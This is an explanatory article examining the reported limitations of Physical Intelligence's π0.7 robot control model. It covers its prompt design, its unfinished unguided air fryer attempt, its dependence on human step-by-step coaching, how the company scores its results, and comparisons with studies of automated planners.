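# Limitations and failures reported for Physical Intelligence's π0.7 robot model

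## What π0.7 is and how it is told what to do

π0.7 is a neural network that controls robots. The US company Physical Intelligence published it on 16 April 2026 and claimed that it shows early signs of recombining learned skills to do new tasks. A single command was not enough for a new task with several stages: when the team asked a robot in one sentence to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it did part of the job and did not finish. When a person gave it one short instruction after another, it got much further.

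According to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026), former Google DeepMind researchers and academics from Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, founded Physical Intelligence in 2024. The company makes control software for robots that other firms build. Its line of models began with π0 in October 2024, and two years later π0.7 was still the newest model it listed by name on its homepage.

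### From camera images to arm movements

π0.7 belongs to a class of systems called vision-language-action models, or VLAs: neural networks that take camera images and a text instruction and output robot movements. Google applied the term in 2023 to a model called RT-2, and Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, explains the principle with one of its demonstrations. Researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter near framed photographs of celebrities. They sent RT-2 a picture from the robot's camera, along with the instruction to move the can to Taylor Swift. RT-2 returned a short string of numbers, which fixed where the gripper should go, at what angle, and how far it should open or close. The arm moved a few inches, the camera supplied a fresh picture, and the cycle began again, dozens of times over for one task. Nothing in that loop requires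 the network to lay out the whole task in advance. It has to produce only the next small movement from the current picture.

π0.7 runs on the same kind of loop. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, the company's paper on the model, describe a backbone with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and a smaller network attached to it. The team took the backbone from Gemma3, an open Google model that handles images and text, and it processes the camera views and the prompt. The attached network, which the company calls the action expert, has 860 million parameters and turns the backbone's internal signals into movements.

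Those movements come in chunks of 50 steps. Most of the company's robots take 50 steps a second, so a chunk covers one second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before it switches to a newer chunk, so the network can correct the robot's movements two or three times a second. To produce a chunk, the action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes, a technique called flow matching. It suits robots because there is often more than one good way to reach for an object, and a network that averaged two good ways could produce a bad one.

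Besides the prompt, the network receives up to four camera views, up to six frames of history for each view at one-second intervals, and the robot's joint positions. The history covers a few seconds of tasks that can last five minutes.

The team trained the network mainly by imitation of recorded attempts. Ai and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}\left(\mathbf{a}_{t:t+H} \mid \mathbf{o}_{t-T:t},\, \mathcal{C}_t\right)\right]$$

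where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of recordings, $\mathbf{o}$ the recent images and joint positions, $\mathcal{C}_t$ the prompt, and $\mathbf{a}$ the chunk of movements that came next in the recording. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ until the recorded movements become as probable as possible, given the images and the prompt. (With flow matching the action expert maximises an approximate lower bound on this quantity.)

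Most of what is new in π0.7 is in the prompt, $\mathcal{C}_t$, which in the company's earlier models contained only a short description of the task. The team also wanted to train π0.7 on slow attempts, failed attempts and recordings of older models. A network trained on such a mixture without labels tends to average good and bad ways of working, so the team labeled the recordings and included the labels in the prompt.

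### One prompt, taken apart

Ai and colleagues give a sample prompt for a robot that peels vegetables. The prompt has seven parts, which come from different sources when the robot runs.

| Part of the prompt | In the peeling example | Meaning | Who or what supplies it at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | peel vegetables | The overall job | The user |
| Subtask instruction | pick up the peeler | The next small step | A person, or a second model called the high-level policy; optional |
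| Subgoal images | Up to three pictures | How the scene should look after the step | An image-generating model, here called the world model; optional |
| Speed | 8000 | Length of the attempt in time steps | The team, with one setting per task |
| Quality | 5 | Score from 1 to 5 for how well the attempt went | The team, always 5 |
| Mistake | false | Whether the robot makes an error in this stretch | The team, always "false" |
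| Control mode | joint | Whether the output numbers refer to the arm's joints or to the position of its gripper | The team, which picks a mode for the task |

The company calls the speed, quality and mistake labels "episode metadata". In training, these labels describe what happened in a recording, and human annotators provide the quality scores and mistake labels. At run time, the same labels work as commands. A prompt with quality 5 and no mistakes steers the network towards the movements paired with those labels in the training data.

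The speed label is a duration in steps, so a smaller number means faster work. At 50 steps a second, 8,000 steps last two minutes and forty seconds. The team sets the label to the 15th percentile of the durations of recorded attempts at the task, so the target is faster than about 85% of them. Ai and colleagues give no separate rule for a task with no recorded attempts.

Subgoal images show details that the instruction leaves out. For example, "Open the fridge door" does not specify how the gripper should hold the handle, but an image can show this. The images come from a world model that the team built from BAGEL, an existing image generator with 14 billion parameters. The world model takes the current camera images, the subtask instruction and the metadata, and generates an image of how the scene should look at the end of the step for each of up to three cameras. It generates new images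 when the subtask instruction changes, or after four seconds if nothing has changed. A person or another model chooses each step, and the world model only illustrates it.

The network can also run on an incomplete prompt, because the team left parts out at random during training. A quarter of the training examples contained subgoal images, and 30% of those had no subtask instruction. 15% of all examples had no metadata at all. The control mode was the only part the team always included.

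### Who chooses the next step

How much human help the robot gets in the company's experiments depends mostly on one line of the prompt, the subtask instruction. The experiments use three arrangements for this line, and the same robot can look very different under each.

In an unguided attempt, the robot gets a single overall command, such as "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", and no person breaks the job into steps. The prompt still includes the presets for quality, mistakes and control mode, but these contain no information about air fryers.

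In coaching, a person watches the robot and gives it short instructions as it works, such as "pick up the sweet potato" or "open the air fryer". The person decides the order of the steps and when to start each one. The network still has to find the object named in the instruction and produce the right arm movements, which is hard in a kitchen that isn't in its training data. Coaching differs from teleoperation, which robotics companies commonly use to record training data, because the coach only gives instructions in words and doesn't steer the arms by remote control.

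The high-level policy is a model that replaces the human coach. Like π0.7, it starts from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma3. It takes the camera images, the overall task and the subtask instructions so far, and outputs the next subtask instruction. To prepare it for a new task, the team fine-tunes it (trains it further on a small, specific set of examples) on what a human coach told the robot in earlier sessions. According to Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, *π0.7* (2026), the team does this after people have coached the robot through the task multiple times.

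Ai and colleagues call the resulting system fully autonomous, which is accurate during the run, since nobody has to speak. But people worked out the steps of the job beforehand. A spectator could not tell such a run from a successful unguided attempt, in which no one had coached the robot on the task. Only the unguided attempt tests whether the system can use what it learned from other jobs to complete a new one, including deciding what to do next.

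### What counts as new and what counts as done

Compositional generalization means doing a new task by combining skills learned separately in other tasks. Physical Intelligence compares it to a language model that has learned to translate English into French and to write in the data format JSON, and can then produce a French translation in JSON without having been trained on that combination. Similarly, a robot would use an unfamiliar kitchen appliance by combining ways of opening, grasping and placing that it learned from other objects. The company says earlier VLAs could recognise an object under a name that was new to them, but could not combine their skills into a new task.

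An attempt is zero-shot if the company collected no training data for the task, or none for the task on that robot. For example, the company had T-shirt folding data from small, light arms but none from the UR5e, a heavy industrial arm, so folding a T-shirt on the UR5e is zero-shot even though the model was well trained on folding. Performing a task on one robot using data from others is called cross-embodiment transfer.

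An attempt is "zero-shot" if the team had recorded no arm movements for the task, regardless of how much a person coached the robot during the attempt. The company captions its video of the unguided air fryer attempt as a "zero-shot prompt", which could suggest that the term means unguided, but the coached attempts were zero-shot too.

The results also come in two kinds of percentage. *Success rate* is the share of attempts that meet the full criterion for success. *Task progress* is the share of a task's scoring points that the robot earned, and it can be high when the robot never finished. The task of toasting a bagel carries seven points:

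- open the toaster oven
- put the bagel in
- close the oven
- turn the knob
- fetch a plate from the cabinet
- take the toast out
- put it on the plate

A robot that does everything except the last of these has made 86% progress, and there is no toast on the plate.

The robot can earn four points for loading the air fryer: one each for opening it, picking up the sweet potato, placing it inside and closing the appliance. It gets no point for switching the air fryer on, although Ai and colleagues introduce the task as using an air fryer to cook a sweet potato. Average progress of 75% could mean that every attempt ended with the air fryer still open, or that three attempts in four were perfect and the fourth scored nothing. The scoring rules for both the bagel and the air fryer list points without a separate criterion for success, so a progress figure for either task doesn't show how often the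 robot completed it.

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 reached 85.6% progress and an 80% success rate when folding T-shirts on the UR5e. An attempt succeeds only if it earns all six points, so successful attempts account for 80 percentage points of the progress. Taken together, the two figures imply that failed attempts earned only about 28% of the available points on average and usually ended far from a folded shirt.

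In tests where the robot had to follow a series of three to six instructions in an unfamiliar kitchen or bedroom, the team instead measured the share of individual instructions it carried out correctly.

### What the company claimed, and where the flaws are on record

Physical Intelligence announced π0.7 as "a step-change in generalization". It claimed that the single model matches separately fine-tuned specialist models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, follows new instructions, and folds laundry on a robot for which no folding data existed. It also claimed that the model can recombine skills to do tasks absent from its training data. The announcement describes this as "early signs" and "first signs" of compositional generalization, while the paper's introduction describes it as "strong signs".

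Much of the evidence against a generous reading of π0.7's results comes from Physical Intelligence itself. The company's announcement includes a video of the unfinished air fryer attempt. In the paper's discussion section, Ai and colleagues acknowledge that success rates are lower on unseen tasks, and that with so much training data it is hard to tell which tasks are unseen. Members of the team also spoke to TechCrunch about the model's failures. The main outside criticism is *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, published by the AI news site The Decoder on 17 April 2026. The article compares the air fryer task with a video from the training data and questions how new the task was.

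## Where a single command was not enough

In the unguided attempt, the team gave the robot only the command "load a sweet potato into the air fryer". After a few false starts, the robot completed only part of the task, which required getting the potato inside and closing the air fryer. Ai and colleagues call this "a reasonable attempt" in the announcement. They published a video of it without a score, and the accompanying text does not list the steps the robot completed.

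### One attempt, several verdicts

Ai and colleagues write in the paper that simply asking for a long new task, like cooking a sweet potato, "would not work". TechCrunch called the attempt passable, while The Decoder says the model fails without guidance. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, in *Former Google Engineers Unveil AI for Robots with ‘Untrained’ Skills*, counts the partly completed task among the model's unexpected abilities, but later notes that the model struggles with complex tasks unless someone prompts it step by step.

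These descriptions all fit an attempt that made some progress on the task but did not complete it. "Reasonable" and "passable" refer to the progress, and "fails" and "would not work" refer to the failure to finish.

Partial progress at loading an air fryer is some evidence of compositional generalization, because the team had recorded no practice at that task and the robot has carried over skills from other jobs. It is very little evidence that the robot is useful, since a person still has to finish the job.

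Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence and a robotics professor at Berkeley, applies the stricter standard to robots in general. According to 机器之心's *宇树风波后，具身智能还值得相信吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on his interview with the podcast The Peterman Pod, Levine said even the first version of ChatGPT was useful because users could rephrase a question after a poor answer and try again. A robot, by contrast, delivers its full value only when it finishes a task by itself. Levine said that needing a person to stand by and guide it through every task nearly defeats the purpose of having a robot.

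Physical Intelligence has not published how often the robot fails without guidance at three tasks: loading an air fryer, unloading one and toasting a bagel. Ai and colleagues chart progress on these tasks only for runs in which a person coached the robot or a high-level policy trained on coaching generated the steps. They describe no unguided attempt at unloading the air fryer or toasting the bagel.

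One failed run is weak evidence of how often the robot fails, since a robot that succeeds half the time would also fail in half of its filmed runs. The paper's unqualified wording suggests that the team saw more failures than the one it published, but the paper gives no count. Without a score for uncoached runs, readers also can't measure how much the coaching helped.

### Length is only part of the reason

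Ai and colleagues attribute the failure to the complexity of such tasks, which have several stages and take up to five minutes of interaction. Over five minutes, the network has to produce between 600 and 1,000 consecutive chunks of movement that together complete the job. Levine gave an example of the limit in an interview about the model, saying that you can't just tell the robot to make toast.

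π0.7 does carry out some long jobs from one command. When the team gives it a coarse instruction such as "take out the trash", the robot opens the cabinet under the sink, moves the trash can out, removes the old bag, fits a new one around the rim, puts the can back and closes the cabinet. The job is scored out of 12 points, three times as many as loading the air fryer. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 does nearly as well as a version of π0.6, the company's earlier model, that they had fine-tuned for the job.

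Complexity alone therefore can't explain the air fryer result. The team had trained π0.7 on recordings of the trash job, so it could learn the whole sequence of movements for that command. The high-level policy may have written subtask instructions during the trash runs, but if so, it had also learned those steps from training data. The team had collected no recordings of loading an air fryer, and the closest ones it found in its own data show a robot closing an air fryer or moving its basket.

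Short memory may make a new job even harder. The network receives only a few seconds of past images, so in an unguided attempt it has to use those to judge how much of the job is done. A closed toaster oven with a bagel inside can look much the same before and after toasting, but the robot should turn the knob before toasting and fetch a plate afterwards. Lee describes a related problem, in which a robot gets stuck repeating an action that doesn't work, and explains that a running summary of what it has already done can help it try something else.

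A coach remembers the earlier steps, and the high-level policy receives a list of them, but the robot in the unguided attempt had no such list. How much this mattered is unknown, because the company published no test of it on new tasks. Among the tasks it was trained on, π0.7 can handle some that require memory, such as putting exactly two scoops of coffee beans into a grinder.

### New tasks that worked from one command

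The same model did carry out several new tasks when the team simply asked. Ai and colleagues tested four kinds, and had deliberately collected no robot data for any of them:

- pressing down the plunger of a French press coffee maker
- scooping rice into a rice cooker
- wiping office items, such as headphones or a ruler, with a cloth
- spinning objects with moving parts, such as a desk fan or a set of gears

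Here the team charted success rates, so partial progress did not count. It reports that the network performed well from the instruction alone and roughly as well when it worked from generated subgoal images. For new tasks in general, the team puts success rates at 60% to 80%. These measured results are better than what the air fryer video shows.

All four tasks involve an unfamiliar object, but the robot hardly has to work out an order of steps. Pressing the plunger is a single downward push through the coffee. The rice cooker was already open, so the robot only had to take the scooper, fill it and tip it out. Wiping and spinning each consist mostly of one kind of motion.

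A further experiment showed that varied training data helped π0.7 with the short new tasks. Ai and colleagues trained one version without the 20% of the data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. Both had the same amount of data, but the version without the most varied part did significantly worse on a selection of those tasks. They did not repeat the comparison on the air fryer or the bagel, so it remains unknown whether even more variety would let the robot finish such a job from one command.

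### Where short ends and long begins

Ai and colleagues do not define a boundary between short and long tasks. Their scoring rules offer one way to look for it.

| Task | Maximum points | Did the team collect robot data for it? | How the team instructed the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the French press plunger | 1 | No | One command |
| Scoop rice into the rice cooker | 3 | No | One command; coaching in a separate test |
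| Wipe office items | None listed | No | One command |
| Spin objects | None listed | No | One command |
| Unload the air fryer | 2 | No | Coaching, or a high-level policy trained on it |
| Load the air fryer | 4 | No | Coaching, or a high-level policy trained on it; one command in the unscored video |
| Toast a bagel | 7 | No | Coaching, or a high-level policy trained on it |
| Take out the trash | 12 | Yes | One command |

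The team treats unloading the air fryer as a long task and scooping rice as a short one, even though unloading carries fewer points. This is partly because some points cover more work than others. In the unloading task, the robot earns one point for picking up all the food (eight fake fries), one for getting all of it onto the plate, and none for pulling out the basket. The number of steps also depends on how they are counted. In the paper's coaching example, the four-point loading task takes five instructions, because gripping the handle and opening the air fryer are separate instructions.

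The number of times the robot has to switch to something different may be a better guide to whether a single command is enough. When it scoops rice, it holds one tool and moves between two open containers. When it loads the air fryer, it has to open the appliance, leave to get the potato, come back, and close it. This explanation fits the few tasks reported, but the team did not set out to test it. Testing it would require new tasks with gradually more stages, each attempted from a single command and scored in the same way.

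The rice task comes closest to a test of coaching against a direct command, since the team ran it both ways. But the results can't be compared, because the team charted success rate for the direct attempts and task progress for the coached ones.

### How small errors multiply

Part of the difficulty of long tasks is plain arithmetic. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a robot gets each step right with probability $p$, that the steps don't affect one another, and that a single failed step ends the attempt. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then

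$$P(\text{finished}) = p^{\,n}$$

If the robot completed each step 90% of the time, which is an assumption and not a measurement of π0.7, it would finish a three-step task about 73% of the time. The rate would be about 66% for four steps, the number of points for loading the air fryer, and about 48% for seven, as in toasting a bagel. To finish 90% of attempts, the robot would need to get each step right about 97.4% of the time over four steps and 98.5% over seven.

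As tasks get longer, average task progress falls more slowly than the chance of finishing, because a robot keeps the points it earned before it failed. Under the same assumptions, its average progress would be about 77% on a four-step task and 67% on a seven-step task, though it would finish fewer than half of its attempts at the longer one.

Real attempts depart from this model in both directions. Lee explains that a robot trained by imitation tends to make errors in clusters, because one mistake puts it in a situation that its training data hardly cover, which makes the next mistake more likely. But a failed step doesn't have to end the attempt. In the air fryer video, the robot did part of the task after its false starts, and Lee describes another of the company's robots that picked up two cardboard boxes by accident, pulled them apart and put one back.

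The arithmetic also doesn't explain why the robot got much further with coaching. The same network moves the arms in both cases. The coach only picks and times the steps, and can repeat an instruction after a failed grasp. A good part of the unguided failure therefore probably came from trouble choosing the next step or detecting that a step had gone wrong. The company could have distinguished between these two problems by having an ordinary language model write out the steps in advance, without watching the robot, but Ai and colleagues report no such run.

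In the company's announcement, Ai and colleagues suggest that a future system might think through possible ways to do an unfamiliar task, turn them into actions, and revise the plan after seeing the outcome. The Decoder points out that π0.7 doesn't yet do this on its own. Lee recounts that the company had already trained π0.5 in 2025 to split a goal such as cleaning the kitchen into smaller actions. But the company has not yet reported a model that can split up and finish a long job for which it has no recordings or coaching sessions.

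## How much the robot depended on step-by-step instructions

How much credit the robot deserves for its progress under coaching depends on how much of the job the person's instructions had already settled.

### A coached run, instruction by instruction

Ai and colleagues illustrate coaching with an air fryer run that takes five instructions. Each instruction specifies part of the job, and the network determines the rest.

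| Instruction | What the words settle | What the network still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| "grasp the handle of the air fryer with the left hand" | Where to start, and with which arm | Where the handle is and how to grip it |
| "open the air fryer with the left hand" | That the same arm does the opening | Which way to pull, and how far |
| "pick up the sweet potato with the right hand" | The next object, and the free arm | Where the potato lies and how to grip its uneven shape |
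| "put the sweet potato into the air fryer" | The destination | The path to the basket, and when to let go |
| "close the air fryer" | That closing is the last step | Which arm to use, and how hard to push |

The plan in the instructions also covers which arm to use. The left arm opens the air fryer, leaving the right arm free to fetch the potato. The last two instructions don't name an arm, but by the fourth the potato is already in the right gripper, so the network only has to choose an arm for the closing movement.

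The instructions for toasting a bagel are more detailed. After the robot closes the toaster oven, the coach tells it to "grasp and turn the bottom right oven toaster knob with the right gripper". The robot doesn't have to infer that a knob starts the oven, which knob to turn, or which arm to use. It still has to find the knob, grip it, and turn it the right way by the right amount. Another instruction includes the white plate's location in the overhead cabinet, so the robot doesn't have to search for it.

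In the company's announcement, Ai and colleagues compare the coaching to the guidance a person might need when first using an appliance, but a person new to toaster ovens would rarely need to be told which hand to use.

The coach also decides when a step is over. An instruction given too early can interrupt a movement, and one given too late delays the task. Ai and colleagues mention a "timing-sensitive instruction handoff" in their description of another task, putting shirts in a bag.

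In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), Hu, Shridhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how the timing of instructions affects a robot's success. A language model wrote the instructions for a simulated two-armed robot, and the researchers changed only the rule for moving on to the next instruction. On tasks with two or three steps, the robot succeeded in 57% of attempts when a detector checked whether each step was complete, as the person watching the robot does in a coached run. It succeeded in 52% when the language model gave a new instruction every eight seconds, and in 44% when the language model had to predict how long each step would take. The detector had access to the simulator's internal data, so it was probably more accurate than one that relies on cameras.

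The network still does a large share of the work, because none of the coach's sentences contains a position, an angle or a force. If a step lasts 20 seconds, the network produces roughly 40 to 67 chunks of movement from one sentence. Ai and colleagues write that this is harder than it seems, because the network has to connect fine-grained instructions to the right objects in the scene.

Levine told TechCrunch that using a toaster "tends to work pretty well" if someone walks the robot through it, but he gave no success rate. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* reproduces the interview.

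### What coaching did for three models

A coach's instructions help only if the model can follow them. Ai and colleagues coached π0.7 and its predecessors, π0.5 and π0.6, through loading an air fryer, unloading one and toasting a bagel. The tasks and the surroundings were new to all three models.

π0.7 made much more progress than the older models, which did very poorly. The chart of the results has no percentages printed on its bars, and the text describes the gap only in words. It therefore supports a ranking of the models, but no exact figure for how far apart they are.

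The company attributes the gap to the older models' weaker ability to follow language. Its tests in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms support this, since π0.7 also carried out a larger share of individual instructions there. But π0.7 differs from its predecessors in several other ways, including its training data and the contents of its prompt, and the coaching experiment can't separate these causes. The experiment does show that a human coach is not enough by itself, because π0.5 and π0.6 also had one and got little done.

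The team also coached π0.7 with and without subgoal images, and the robot did even better with them. The images only illustrate the step that the coach has just named, so they must have helped the robot carry out the steps, not plan them. The robot's movements could therefore still be improved when it had only the coach's words. The best coached runs combined a person's instructions, π0.7 and the world model.

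### Was the plan all that was missing?

The coached runs suggest that the network could already make the right movements and lacked only the plan. The main evidence is that coaching changes none of the network's parameters, so the network could already produce every movement the robot made under coaching, given the right prompt.

Live coaching does not change the network, so the robot would need the same instructions again the next day. The article that BusinessGhana reproduces suggests that coaching could let robots improve in real time without retraining, but that improvement lasts only while someone keeps giving instructions.

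Planning aside, a coach's short commands may also help because they resemble the training data more closely than the overall command does. The team annotated segments of its recordings with descriptions of the current step, so the network learned to connect short phrases with short stretches of movement. One of the two air fryer recordings that Ai and colleagues found in the company's own data is labeled "push the frying basket into the airfryer". The coach's "close the air fryer" is similar to that label, but the team had no recording labeled with the whole job of loading a sweet potato.

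So a coach may be both choosing the next step and putting it into words that the network can connect with familiar movements. Other developers handle the wording deliberately. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) describes a robot controller that predicts video of what should happen next. A vision-language model breaks long tasks into steps and describes each step in detail, matching the format of the training captions.

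#### A test with the wrong step

One way to separate the two explanations is to give a robot a command that is familiar in form but wrong for the situation. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this in simulated kitchens with two robot models from other developers. These models succeeded in 79% and 86% of attempts at single skills, such as opening a cabinet, but often got stuck partway through longer tasks.

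The researchers collected 500 situations in which a robot had made no progress for 320 time steps. They restored the simulator to each situation and let the same model continue under different instructions. Within another 320 time steps, the robot completed the correct next step 4.6 times as often when instructed to do that step as when given the overall command.

Two other kinds of instruction were also tested on 228 of the situations. Rephrasing the overall command made almost no difference. Naming a wrong step in the same short format as the correct one made the robot less likely to finish the task than keeping the original command. Familiar wording was therefore not enough without the right content, which supports the view that a missing plan was part of the problem.

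But the factor of 4.6 makes the effect look larger than it was. Tao and colleagues also report that the improvement amounted to 10.5 percentage points. If $b$ is the share of continuations in which the robot completed the step under the original command, the two figures give

$$4.6\,b = b + 10.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b \approx 2.9$$

Naming the right step raised the completion rate from about 3% to about 13%. In the other 87% of continuations, the robot did not complete the step in time even with the correct instruction. The time limit may explain some of these failures, and others may have happened because the robot was stuck in a position that its training data hardly covered. Tao and colleagues conclude that the models lacked the next step rather than the skill, but their figures better support the weaker claim that the next step was one of the things missing.

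#### Short tasks and long ones

The experiments by Hu and colleagues point more clearly to planning. Without a planner, their simulated robot succeeded in 69.6% of attempts at short tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl. Adding a basic planner didn't change that rate, but it raised the success rate on long tasks from 25% to 41%.

The rule for multiplying errors from step to step gives a rough idea of how much of the original shortfall came from planning. Four of the five long tasks consist of two short ones, and the fifth consists of three. If each step worked 69.6% of the time, independently of the others, the average success rate would be

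$$\frac{4 \times 0.696^2 + 0.696^3}{5} \approx 46\%$$

The robot did much worse than this estimate without a planner but came close to it with the basic planner, so clumsy individual movements don't fully explain its failures without one. The estimate is crude because the steps in the long tasks don't exactly match the short tasks, but it suggests that splitting the command into steps removed most of the extra difficulty.

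Hu and colleagues also replaced the robot model with a scripted controller that carried out short commands almost perfectly. With their full planning system, the controller succeeded in about 95% of attempts at a set of difficult long tasks, but removing parts of that system could reduce the success rate to nearly zero. Good movements alone were not enough for these tasks, although some of the drop may have come from phrasing, because the controller did nothing unless it recognised the verbs and nouns in a command.

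#### When correct instructions don't help

Correct instructions can also make a robot do worse. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) trained a small language model to give instructions to π0.5 without changing π0.5 itself. The first version learned from descriptions of what robots were doing in videos. Its step-by-step instructions helped in simulated scenes like those the language model had trained on, but in unfamiliar scenes they made π0.5 do worse than the original command alone.

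The researchers then tried 16 rewordings of each sequence of instructions on the robot and trained the language model on those that worked best. In familiar scenes, the final system improved π0.5's performance by 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on a real arm. The effect of wording suggests that the network lacked more than a plan. Physical Intelligence had the same problem with π0.7, its researcher Lucy Shi told TechCrunch. In an early air fryer experiment, half an hour of rewording raised the success rate from 5% to 95%, according to the article on BusinessGhana.

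Jeong and colleagues add that some behaviors can't be prompted by any wording of the instruction. The text may have no effect on the network's actions, or the network may never have learned the movement. For example, a robot trained to pick up and place objects may not have learned to pour from a cup.

The lack of a plan is probably still the main reason π0.7 struggled with the air fryer. But subgoal images helped, and performance depended on how instructions were worded, which both indicate that the network needed more than the right plan to make the right movements. Ai and colleagues could have measured the two effects separately by coaching the robot with correct steps in unusual words and with wrong steps in familiar words, but they report neither test.

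### Turning coaching sessions into a high-level policy

Live coaching doesn't change π0.7 itself, but Ai and colleagues use the recorded sessions to train the high-level policy that replaces the coach. This policy learns to predict the coach's next instruction at each moment of a session. The session's camera images show it what the scene looked like when the coach moved on to a new instruction. Because the policy outputs text, nobody has to record new arm movements by remote control to train it.

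The team tested the result on five tasks:

- scooping rice into a rice cooker
- moving a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, when the training data only showed the opposite direction
- loading an air fryer
- unloading an air fryer
- toasting a bagel

On all five, the robot made roughly as much progress with the high-level policy as with a live coach. As in the coaching experiment, the bars have no printed percentages, so the size of any remaining difference is uncertain.

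The rice task adds little to the result, since π0.7 could already do it from one command. The bagel task is a harder test because the high-level policy has to work through a sequence of instructions worth seven points and judge from the images when to move on to the next one. The policy still matched the coach, which means the coach's decisions during these tasks were regular enough for a model to learn from recordings.

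The high-level policy replaces the live coach, but it still relies on steps that a person worked out for each task. It also can't make up for movements that π0.7 gets wrong. If π0.7 often drops the toast when a person instructs it, it will probably do so just as often when the high-level policy instructs it.

It is unclear how much work it takes to prepare a new task, because Ai and colleagues don't give the number of coaching sessions in the announcement or the paper. Ten short sessions would take far less work than recording demonstrations by remote control, but several hundred might not. The paper also doesn't make clear whether one high-level policy handled all five tasks or each task had its own.

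Ai and colleagues report no test on a different appliance either. Some of the coach's instructions are specific to one machine. An instruction to turn the bottom right knob, for example, would be wrong on a toaster oven that starts with a button or has its timer at the top. The published results don't show whether the high-level policy learned how toaster ovens work in general, in which case it would adapt its instructions to a new oven, or just memorised the sequence.

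### Planners in place of the coach

Physical Intelligence has proposed that a future model could "think through" an unfamiliar task. In February 2025, it had already published a related method for robots to think through complex tasks step by step while taking feedback from people. Since π0.7 came out, other groups have tested how well an automated planner can replace the coach.

#### A planner that writes its own steps

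Hu and colleagues used a general-purpose model from Google's Gemini 2.5 family as the planner. It receives the overall task and the camera images, and writes one command at a time that the robot should be able to carry out within ten seconds. No person prepares the steps or coaches the robot through the task beforehand.

The researchers compared a basic planner with one that combined the choices that worked best in their experiments. The better planner reasons before it answers, and it gives a new command when a detector signals that the previous one is complete. Along with the images, it receives a written description of the scene and a summary of what worked in ten earlier attempts at the same task. Those attempts serve a similar purpose to coaching sessions, but the planner directs them itself.

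In simulation, the success rate on long tasks was 67% with the better planner and 41% with the basic one. Part of this advantage came from information that a real robot would not have, such as exactly which objects were touching. But a version of the better planner that used only camera images still helped a real two-armed robot put 12 of 15 pieces of fruit on plates of the same color, compared with 9 for the basic planner and 3 for the robot model alone. The gap between the better planner and no planner is large, but with so few pieces, the gap between the two planners could be due to chance.

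In these experiments, giving the planner a longer history of the current attempt made little difference. But the planner could see everything relevant on the table, and never had to remember whether the bagel in a closed oven had already been toasted. The result therefore doesn't show that memory matters less for planning than the air fryer failure implies.

Hu and colleagues also repeated the comparison with π0.5 in a different simulator. The overall commands were indirect, such as a request for the drink that people pour over cereal, so the planner had to interpret them as well as put the steps in order. The better planner raised the success rate from 43% to 84%. When the researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on a single instruction, it became less responsive to others, and its success rate under a planner fell from 73% to 32%. This fits the coaching experiment on π0.7 and its predecessors, because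 a planner, like a human coach, depends on a robot model that follows instructions.

#### A planner that gets in the way

The results of Tao and colleagues give less support for keeping a planner in charge throughout a task. Their automated coach, a ready-made vision-language model with no extra training, uses the camera images to pick the next step from a list prepared for each task. On the robots that were already stuck, it achieved 91% of the improvement that came from always naming the correct step.

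When the coach directed the robot for whole attempts at 18 tasks, however, the success rate fell from 47.4% to 41.9%. The coached robot completed 28.7% of the attempts it had failed alone, or about 15% of all attempts. Since the overall rate still fell, it must have failed more than 40% of the attempts it had completed alone. Some of these might have failed on a second try even without the coach, but Tao and colleagues also found that the coach redirected robots that were on course to finish.

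A planner that gives step-by-step instructions only when the robot needs them could avoid some of this damage. Jeong and colleagues built such a system for π0.5. It predicts at the start of an attempt whether the instructions will help and, if not, leaves the original command in place.

Tao and colleagues instead used the coach only for training. They kept the coached attempts that succeeded, replaced the step-by-step instructions in the recordings with the overall command, and fine-tuned one of the robot models on them. The model then completed 59.3% of attempts when given only the overall command. The coach used for this result received a text description of the simulated scene. With a coach that received only camera images, the figure was 56.8%. Training on the same amount of additional human demonstrations raised the model's success rate to only 49.4%.

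Tao and colleagues taught the robot model itself to move on to the next step, whereas the coaching for π0.7 was used to train a separate high-level policy that has to run alongside the network. They trained only the part of the model that predicts what should happen next and left the part that produces the movements unchanged, so the improvement is further evidence that planning had been part of the problem. But somebody still had to prepare the list of steps for each task.

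The table compares the success of each robot model on its own with its success when a planner directed it during the task.

| Test | Where the steps came from | One command only | With a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: simulated tabletop, long tasks | The planner wrote them | 25% | 41% (basic), 67% (better) |
| Hu and colleagues: real robot sorting fruit | The planner wrote them | 3 of 15 pieces | 9 of 15 (basic), 12 of 15 (better) |
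| Hu and colleagues: π0.5 in simulation | The planner wrote them | 43% | 70% (basic), 84% (better) |
| Tao and colleagues: 18 simulated kitchen tasks | The planner chose from a prepared list | 47% | 42% |

#### Unfamiliar appliances

Google also promotes an automated coach as part of a larger system. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that works out the steps of a task, directs a separate VLA and tracks progress until the job is done. According to the announcement, it can manage tasks that last several minutes and correct itself when a step fails. The human coach did these things for π0.7, but the announcement gives no success rates for Gemini Robotics ER 2.

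The planners with published success rates had an easier job than π0.7's coach. Hu and colleagues' robots only had to pick up and place objects, and the kitchen tasks used by Tao and colleagues came with a list of steps. Hu and colleagues found that small planners did about as well as large ones, and they mention π0.7 as a system that performs well with a small high-level policy. They caution that larger planners may matter more when a robot has to use an unfamiliar interface, such as a new coffee machine. The planner would then have to work out which part opens and which button or knob to use, as the person coaching π0.7 did with the toaster oven.

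## Sensitivity to wording and to the rest of the prompt

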